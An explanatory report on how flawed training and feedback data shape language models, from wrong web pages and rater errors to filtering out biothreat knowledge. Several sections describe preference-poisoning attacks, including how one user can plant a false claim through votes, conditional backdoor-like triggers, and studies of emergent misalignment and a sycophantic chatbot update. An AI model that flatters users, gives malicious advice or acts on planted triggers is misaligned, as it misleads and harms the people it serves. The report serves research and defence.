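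All of these methods depend on a known mathematical relationship between the correct answer to one question and the correct answers to random others. Language has no obvious equivalent. For example, nobody can work out whether to oil a brake pad from a model's answers to random, unrelated questions. Rewording the question is a weaker substitute, and the team argues that averaging over similar inputs fails against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the answers to all of them at once.

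## What do mistaken documents and careless raters do to a model?

Most people who post wrong advice believe it, and most raters who pick the worse of two chatbot answers are tired, hurried or don't know the subject well enough. Unlike attackers, they don't adapt to a developer's filters. The damage they do depends mainly on which questions they get wrong and how many others make the same mistake.

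### Strange text and wrong answers

The probability that training text contains a given context followed by a given token is

P(context) × P(next token | context)

Junk changes the first factor, and a false sentence such as the one about Copenhagen changes the second. A large enough model can learn to keep junk separate from ordinary text, but only where it can distinguish the two.

Mohri and colleagues added a large number of pages with the words in random order to a model's training data. The model's predictions on normal text improved when averaged over whole pages, but not on the first token of a page. At that point nothing shows whether the page is scrambled, so the model can't tell the two kinds of page apart. It has the same problem throughout a page that sincerely recommends oiling brake pads, because the page looks like good advice from beginning to end.

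The earlier figures for astronomy and world religions come from a count, across four subjects, of how often the web contradicts a textbook. The table gives average numbers of Common Crawl pages.

| Subject | Support the answer | Contradict it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
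| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

In medical genetics, the worst of the four, about one in 13 of the pages that took a side was wrong. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the wrong answer about 8% of the time, and one that always gave the more common answer would do better. But this is an average, and wrong pages may be in the majority on some questions. The researchers also picked subjects whose questions contain rare keywords, which probably leaves out most popular misconceptions, since people discuss those in everyday words.

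### Scattered errors and shared ones

A model can be more accurate than any of the sources it learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, then simulated sources who wrote about it. Each source knew only 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the writing of 100 sources, it got more than 80% of the facts right.

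This works because the sources that are wrong tend to give different wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 sources give the right answer to any one question. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, only about two sources give each one. The model benefits only if it always gives its most probable answer. When the team sampled its answers at random according to its own probabilities, it was right about as often as a single source. *Transcendence* (2024) reports a similar effect in chess, where a model trained only on games by players up to a certain strength could outplay all of them.

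Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and then a vote doesn't help. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write more about it. For two sources a and b, the condition is

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well a source does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that comes from the source, and E is the average over questions. For squeaking brakes, this means that mechanics have to write more than hobbyists do.

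Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested shared errors directly. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random. In others they all came from one false rule, applied consistently to every problem of a type. He then measured

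share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

which is 50% for a model that only copies the frequencies in its data. Against random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. Against the consistent false rule it was 48.8%, and the small shortfall below 50% came mostly from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. A larger version of the experiment, with 3.08 billion parameters, gave 56.6% and 49.3%. When the models had to write their own solutions, the 86-million-parameter one was right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

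These models modestly preferred the truth to scattered errors but did not prefer it to a consistent error. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model ranked it above the truth in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, the figure rose to 90%. There is at least one exception that Krestnikov can't explain, in which the truth was somewhat preferred to a false rule that affected only the first step of a calculation.

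The preference for the truth is also weaker than it looks on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on that test, and he has since withdrawn three of its claims. In the smallest model, replacing one false rule with two raised the score on the usual test from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at 48%. The score rose without any new preference for the truth, because the model was dividing the same amount of error between two wrong answers, which left each less likely than the correct one.

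Copied mistakes are much worse for a developer than original ones. If twenty sites misprint a bolt's tightening torque in twenty different ways, the correct figure has to appear on only a few pages to be the most common. But when twenty sites repeat the mistaken advice that oil cures squeaking, the correct advice has to appear on more than twenty to outnumber it. Removing duplicates helps when the sites have copied the same paragraph, but people who pass on a belief usually put it in their own words.

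We also cannot rely on a model to discount text that it can recognize as suspicious. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training Llama on machine-written documents that stated false facts. Before this training, the model rated many of the documents as very likely machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

### Bad advice in one subject, bad behaviour in others

The mistakes described so far affect answers to the questions they are about, but fine-tuning on wrong answers can have a much wider effect, called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure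 code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious in ways its developer had not intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and for the newer GPT-4.1 the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

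In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), tested the effect of training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each of the eight produced emergent misalignment. When a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder for a reader to catch.

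Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The feature with the strongest effect was active on the speech of morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A likely explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate one who gives bad advice and has other bad habits too.

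Innocent documents could therefore contribute to the problem. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that matched persona features in four open models, and found many stories about villains and domination. The people who wrote these stories were not malicious, incompetent or useless. But this kind of search doesn't show that a model trained without the stories would lack the features.

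There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked their eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that reported rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold the researchers set. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways.

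Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment came late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before it appeared, so a developer could stop early and lose little of the skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that the skill and the misbehaviour were too closely connected for this to work. The newer study is probably the better guide because it covers more models, including much larger ones. To stop early, though, a developer would have to test for misalignment during training.

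Honest mistakes may not have this effect. Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments came from a model that was instructed to be wrong and was wrong every time. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. The hobbyist's page is wrong about oil but probably right about chains and tyres, so it is poor evidence for a character who wants cyclists to crash.

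### How much bad data is enough

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. On ordinary questions, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The internal feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the model still passed every behavioural test.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found misalignment that ordinary questions rarely revealed in models trained on a mix of insecure code and good answers to everyday requests. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. The rate was 25.0% when the researchers told the model to write its answer as a string in the programming language Python, which made the test look more like the bad data. Reducing the insecure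 code to 20% of the data lowered that rate only to 22.3%.

| Bad data | Test | Share of bad data at which the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary questions | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary questions | 25% |
| Either of these (Wang and colleagues) | Activity of the internal feature | 5% |
| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Questions that resemble the bad data | 5% |

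Another of their datasets consisted of recipes, 20% of them fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had apparently learned from the clean recipes to misbehave only on prompts related to fish. Clean number lists had the same effect with the hidden German backdoor, but here nobody had set out to plant a trigger. A supplier with one careless or dishonest contributor could produce such a dataset by accident if that contributor always worked on the same subject.

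Good data added afterwards has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 examples of good everyday answers. The model then seemed well behaved in ordinary tests, but prompts that resembled code still brought the misbehaviour back. Secure code may repair the model more thoroughly because it contradicts the bad examples on their own subject.

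*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025), a third study of proportions, tested GPT-4o with 10% to 90% correct data in four subjects. The study is hard to use because its results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant, while its conclusion describes it as dramatic.

All these percentages come from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, where one bad contractor could supply a quarter of the data. No single source makes up a quarter of a pretraining corpus. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on checking the data they use near the end of training.

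### Judging raters by their agreement

Post-training uses people's judgments directly. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A wrong choice can therefore affect the assistant more than a wrong sentence in a document. For example, if raters tend to prefer confident answers, the assistant becomes more confident in general.

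Developers usually don't know which choice was right, but they can still estimate how reliable each rater is. The statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how in 1979, for medical records in which several doctors had noted different answers from the same patient. The simplest case has yes-or-no questions and raters whose mistakes are independent. If raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

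agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let a = 2p − 1 for each rater, so that a is zero for someone who tosses a coin and one for someone who is always right. The equation then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = a₁a₂

Three raters form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

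a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

and a₁ is 0.8, which means that rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3, and nobody had to look up a single answer. It does assume that the raters are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full method handles questions with more than two possible answers and allows for raters who make some mistakes more often than others. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

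Combining raters improves accuracy for the same reason that scattered errors on the web cancel. Three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

or 89.6%, and five such raters would reach 94.2%. If the three share every error, their majority is right 80% of the time, exactly like each of them alone. Reality is probably somewhere in between. The middle row of this table supposes that everybody gets a tenth of the questions wrong and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall.

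| Errors | Majority of three | Majority of a very large number |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 89.6% | Nearly 100% |
| A tenth of questions fool everyone | 86.9% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% |

The method for estimating reliability also fails when raters share errors. Three raters who make identical mistakes always agree, so the formula gives all of them a perfect score. If a fourth rater answers correctly, he will look like the unreliable one. One dishonest person with three accounts can produce the same result.

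Raters seem to share many errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common ones, such as choosing the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the chance of a wrong choice as depending on the pair of answers. The reassuring theorems about random noise don't cover cases where a type of answer misleads most raters.

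*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of choices that a model disagreed with in HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices between chatbot answers. A model trained on the original choices beat the model it started from in 51.0% of comparisons, and training on the reversed choices raised this to 55.7%. On a dataset of summaries, reversing 20% of the choices raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The reversals seem to have corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of the human choices were wrong, because some of the disagreements will have been matters of taste.

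### Ratings meant to mislead

A malicious rater can do more damage than a careless one with the same number of wrong choices, by picking which ones to get wrong. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack meant to make a model write needlessly long answers, which cost more to produce. Reversing carefully selected choices worked much better than reversing random choices of the same kind.

Attackers can also add comparisons to the data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the planted pairs favoured answers that mentioned a chosen name in a chosen tone, such as answers that mentioned a company favourably. The reward model learned to prefer such answers even to those that honest raters had liked best, although no training pair compared the two. A developer searching the data for suspicious verdicts on good answers would therefore have found none.

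It isn't clear how many bad ratings an attacker needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may have to add many comparisons to mislead the model. Reversing existing choices takes fewer changes, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes recent attacks that reverse only a small, well-chosen subset. This is partly because each reversal takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. But only someone with access to the dataset, such as a dishonest contractor, can reverse choices that other people have made.

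*LLM Hypnosis* shows that if a developer trains a model on user feedback, a single user with no special access can teach it a false claim using only prompts and votes. The user writes a prompt that makes the model include the claim in some answers and not in others, then votes up the answers that contain it and votes down the rest. After training on those votes, the model makes the claim to people who have never seen the prompt. In the paper's 2025 version, a few hundred votes had a measurable effect, and adding honest feedback from other users did not remove it. The votes look normal, so a developer would have to examine the prompts or limit how much any one account can contribute.

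### Polite users and a flattering chatbot

Feedback can also ruin a model when every user is sincere. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping assistant that learned each night from the reactions of simulated users. Some of these users were too polite to complain. When the assistant failed to find their shoes, they thanked it for trying and left, and the system sometimes recorded this as a success. In two of five runs, the assistant did nearly as well as a version that learned from the true outcomes. In the other three, one to three such thank-yous on the first night were enough to ruin it. It scored between 0 and 3 on the next test, compared with about 60 in a successful run, and never recovered. From then on, almost everything it learned came from its own failures.

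The best-known case with real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its assistants on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,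 attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Still, the ratings explanation fits what we know about shared errors. Millions of people pressed those buttons, so random mistakes would have cancelled almost completely, while a shared liking for agreement would have remained.

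The checks before release didn't catch the same preference. OpenAI had let a small number of users try the new version, and they liked it. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and followed the users' judgment. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have given a more precise measure of how much people enjoy being agreed with.

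## Do useless documents do any harm?

Training on useless text takes computing power that could have gone to better text. It may also make the model worse, but experimental results on this appear to conflict.

### Invented people and stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented people, gave each six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. The attributes were random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about one.

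The researchers then added junk, so that only one eighth of the tokens described the people of interest. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. Training ran eight times as long, so the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. Although the junk displaced no useful text, the model stored as little as a twentieth as many useful facts as it had without the junk.

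| Junk in the training data | Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Seven eighths | 100 | 5% |
| Seven eighths | 300 | 33% |
| Seven eighths | 600 | 67% |
| Seven eighths | 1,000 | 77% |
| Seven eighths, about the same 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |
| Seven eighths, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Seven eighths, with a marker on useful text | 300 | 100% |

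Longer training recovered most of the loss, but the run with 1,000 repetitions took 80 times as long as the clean one. Junk that kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned those facts and further repetition no longer changed it. The harmful junk looked exactly like the useful text and was new every time, as with the serial numbers of random products.

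The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. They suggest that developers add the domain name to every page so that a model can learn on its own which sites are worth storing facts from.

### Further training on popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) drew two sets of 1.22 million tokens each from a million Twitter posts. The set they called junk contained posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the comparison set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. They further trained four existing models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of the two sets, then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 example answers.

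The table gives scores out of 100 for the most sensitive model, Llama 3 8B. In one test, the model answers school science questions by reasoning step by step. In the other, it must find information in long texts.

| Training posts | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 |
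| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 |

In 84% of its wrong answers to the science questions, the model trained only on junk had skipped the reasoning altogether. We would roughly expect this from training on very short texts, but length isn't the whole explanation. Junk lowered the score on the science questions by 16.6 points when the team selected posts by popularity alone, and by 10.0 when they selected by length alone. Even after fine-tuning on 50,000 example answers, the model scored 17.3 points below the original.

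A different definition of junk gave a milder result. The team had GPT-4o-mini pick out superficial or sensational posts, regardless of popularity. Training on these alone lowered the science score to 67.7, but when better posts made up one fifth of the mixture, the score was 77.6, as good as the original model's.

The study supports only limited conclusions. The effect varied a lot between models, and in Qwen3 4B the same popular junk lowered the science score only from 90.3 to 86.4. It also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap in long-text scores between models trained on junk and those trained on comparison posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, even the comparison posts lowered the long-text score to 40.3. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training aggressively on a small, uniform dataset after the model's other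 training. Size alone did not prevent harm, since a version with 70 billion parameters still lost more than 5% on the harder science questions. All the data came from Twitter, and none of it was mixed into a full pretraining run. The result is most relevant to developers who keep updating a finished model with new text from social media.

### Large models trained without a filter

Mohri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared their random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with the five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2.1% and half of the text. On each dataset they trained models of several sizes, for anything from a short run to many passes over the data, and looked for the lowest loss the dataset could produce with any amount of compute. They measured loss on three collections of cleaner text, one of them educational web pages, which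 should if anything have favoured the filters.

Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered versions, however long training ran. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. The strictest filter had left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a large model, so the team also tested that filter with 100 million tokens. The unfiltered sample still did better in the larger models.

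They then deliberately added junk, either random strings made from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words or further web pages with their words in random order, the latter in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. In larger models the random strings did almost no harm, and the scrambled pages helped. A model with 330 million parameters did better with scrambled pages than without them after about 11 billion training tokens, except at the largest dose, where it had not caught up after 100 billion. A model can still learn from a scrambled page about France that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

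To test whether this would hold for the whole web, the team repeated the comparison on larger samples, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared only the unfiltered text and the 13% of it that the RefinedWeb rules keep. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text began to give better results than the filtered text after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over one of 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never gave better results on the largest sample.

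Extending these trends to all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl from before 2023, they estimate that training without a filter would win at about 10³⁰ operations. That is some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and ten times what a forecast they cite expects by 2030. Training a model with M parameters on N tokens takes about 6MN operations, so with four passes over the archive,

M ≈ 10³⁰ / (6 × 4 × 240 × 10¹²) ≈ 170 trillion parameters

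The projection extrapolates 24,000-fold beyond the largest sample tested, so there is little reason to trust the exact figure. It also doesn't estimate when unfiltered text would beat the stricter quality classifiers. The finding that larger models tolerate more junk is much better supported.

### Model size, computing power and scarce data

A filter keeps some junk out of the training data, but it also removes whatever the model could have learned from that junk. Which effect is larger depends on whether the developer runs out of computing power or good text first.

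Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 15.1 trillion tokens, like the K2 Team. The RefinedWeb rules would leave about 31 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, twice as many as the developer can use, so dropping the rules would only replace better text with worse. DCLM-Baseline, the strictest of the five filters, leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, so the developer would go through them about four times. Mohri and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found diminishing returns from repeating data after about four passes. A developer training on ten times as many tokens would have good reason to loosen that filter.

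Goyal and colleagues had made this argument in 2024, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They studied models that learn from pictures and text together, and concluded that the right strictness depends on the computing budget, and that the filter should be looser when the budget is large. The newer experiments show that model size matters separately, because a small model doesn't catch up however long it trains.

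Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks, some of which could be junk. If the model has room for r independent patterns and the data contains ρ of them, the lowest possible error is

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ

where the σs are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A model with room for all of them loses nothing by learning the junk as well. A smaller model keeps the strongest patterns, so common junk can push out something useful but rare.

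The proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks never overlap, so each input identifies its task. Random strings nearly meet this condition, but the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper don't, because nothing in a sentence about an unimportant person shows that it isn't worth storing. Their marker distinguished useful text from useless text, which probably explains why it helped so much.

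The two studies also measured different things. A fact that appears 100 times in a corpus hardly affects the average loss on ordinary text, so a model could improve on average while storing fewer rare facts. Mohri and colleagues did run three question-answering tests, with similar but noisier results, though the questions were easy. Nobody seems to have tested whether a large model trained on unfiltered text stores fewer facts about obscure subjects.

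Dropping the filters would also help malicious sources. Graf and colleagues estimated that only about 5.5% of pages with a planted comment got through the filters. Without filters, an attacker would have to post about 350 comments to get 250 into the training set, instead of 6,300. Dropping the filters would also remove the quality classifier that rejected the jumbled text Bouaziz and colleagues used as poison. A large model may be able to ignore useless text, but in the experiments on triggered backdoors, larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

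### How much of the web AI writes

The sample Mohri and colleagues used dates from before 2023 and probably contains little text written by AI, but newer crawls contain a lot of it. Such text can be useful, and many developers deliberately train on synthetic data, but nobody has selected the AI text on the open web for training.

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Among English-only pages the share was 32.8%, and it would pass half in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent pace.

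Small, obscure sites account for most of the growth in AI text. In August 2026 its share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It was 29.5% on .com pages but only about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. A developer who prefers well-linked or institutional sites will therefore collect less AI text without having to detect it.

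Other measurements give very different figures, partly because they count different pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the company Graphite, which looked only at new articles.

| Source of the figure | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
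|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

New pages contain more AI text than old ones, which explains the last two rows. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical.

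The gap between 32.8% and 10% is harder to explain, because both studies cover existing English pages and use the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew simply counted the pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for errors, using older crawls to estimate false alarms and labelled texts to estimate misses. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of them that a detector catches and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

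share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If f is about 1%, as it was in Pew's crawls from before ChatGPT, both figures can be right only if the detector catches just 28% of AI pages. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The pages they kept made up 58% of the archive, so even if none of the excluded pages contained AI text, the 32.8% would fall only to about 19%, and the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

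### Training on the output of earlier models

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, mistakes and omissions could build up from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this worry famous under the name "model collapse".

Rare content is the first to go. Suppose one document in a million explains how to clean oil off a brake disc, and each new model trains on a million documents written by the previous one. Even if that model writes about the subject exactly as often as its own training data did, the chance that none of the million documents mentions it is

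(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Any generation's data may omit the advice, and once it does, no later model can learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that, in a simplified statistical model, total collapse is unavoidable if every generation trains only on synthetic data, but enough real data in each generation prevents it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most of these studies threw away the old data at every step, whereas new text on the web is mostly added to the old. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose with every generation and the text became garbled. But the loss stayed level or fell when the team added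 the new stories to all the earlier ones.

They also proved a version of this for linear models. If synthetic data replaces the old data, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total in generation i, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/i². The total then stays below

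1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model, however many generations follow. Having more data isn't enough by itself. When the team made each dataset larger but entirely synthetic, the error still grew without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of the number of generations.

The language experiment was small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written its "original" stories. With pictures of faces, accumulating the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *Position* (2025) describes an opposing school, which holds that models degrade as long as synthetic text keeps any lasting share of the data. The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, but a model whose error stays limited can still be worse than one trained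 on human writing alone.

For now, developers can easily keep the old text in their training data by using Common Crawl's archives, which go back to 2008. AI-written pages can't displace anything in the crawls made before ChatGPT, but those crawls contain no human writing about anything that has happened since.

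## Does leaving a subject out of the data keep a model ignorant of it?

Most filters try to separate good text from bad text on the same subjects. For a few subjects, such as biological weapons, a developer may want to keep all knowledge of the subject out of a model, which means removing accurate sources as well as inaccurate ones. This is easier in one respect, because pages on a specialised subject share a vocabulary, whereas a page that recommends oiling brake pads uses the same words as a page that warns against it.

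Ignorance matters most in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can train such a model further, so it has to stay ignorant even when people try to teach it the missing subject.

### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on public questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

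The filter has two stages. The first checks each pretraining document for words from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier then sorts the rest into documents to keep and documents to drop. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

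The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. Adding the classifier in midtraining reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. The filter still discarded a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier had a recall of 98%, but that only 44% of what it flagged was on the forbidden subject.

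The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. The table gives the scores O'Brien and colleagues reported. Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
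| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list in pretraining, both stages in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The two biology tests differ because a model that sees all the options can sometimes guess the answer from them. On the original question set, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained. When the filtered models had to judge each option separately, they did about as well as chance.

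The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best of those safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

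Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what these models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good text on the subject would be harder to get, and point out that the question set and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make.

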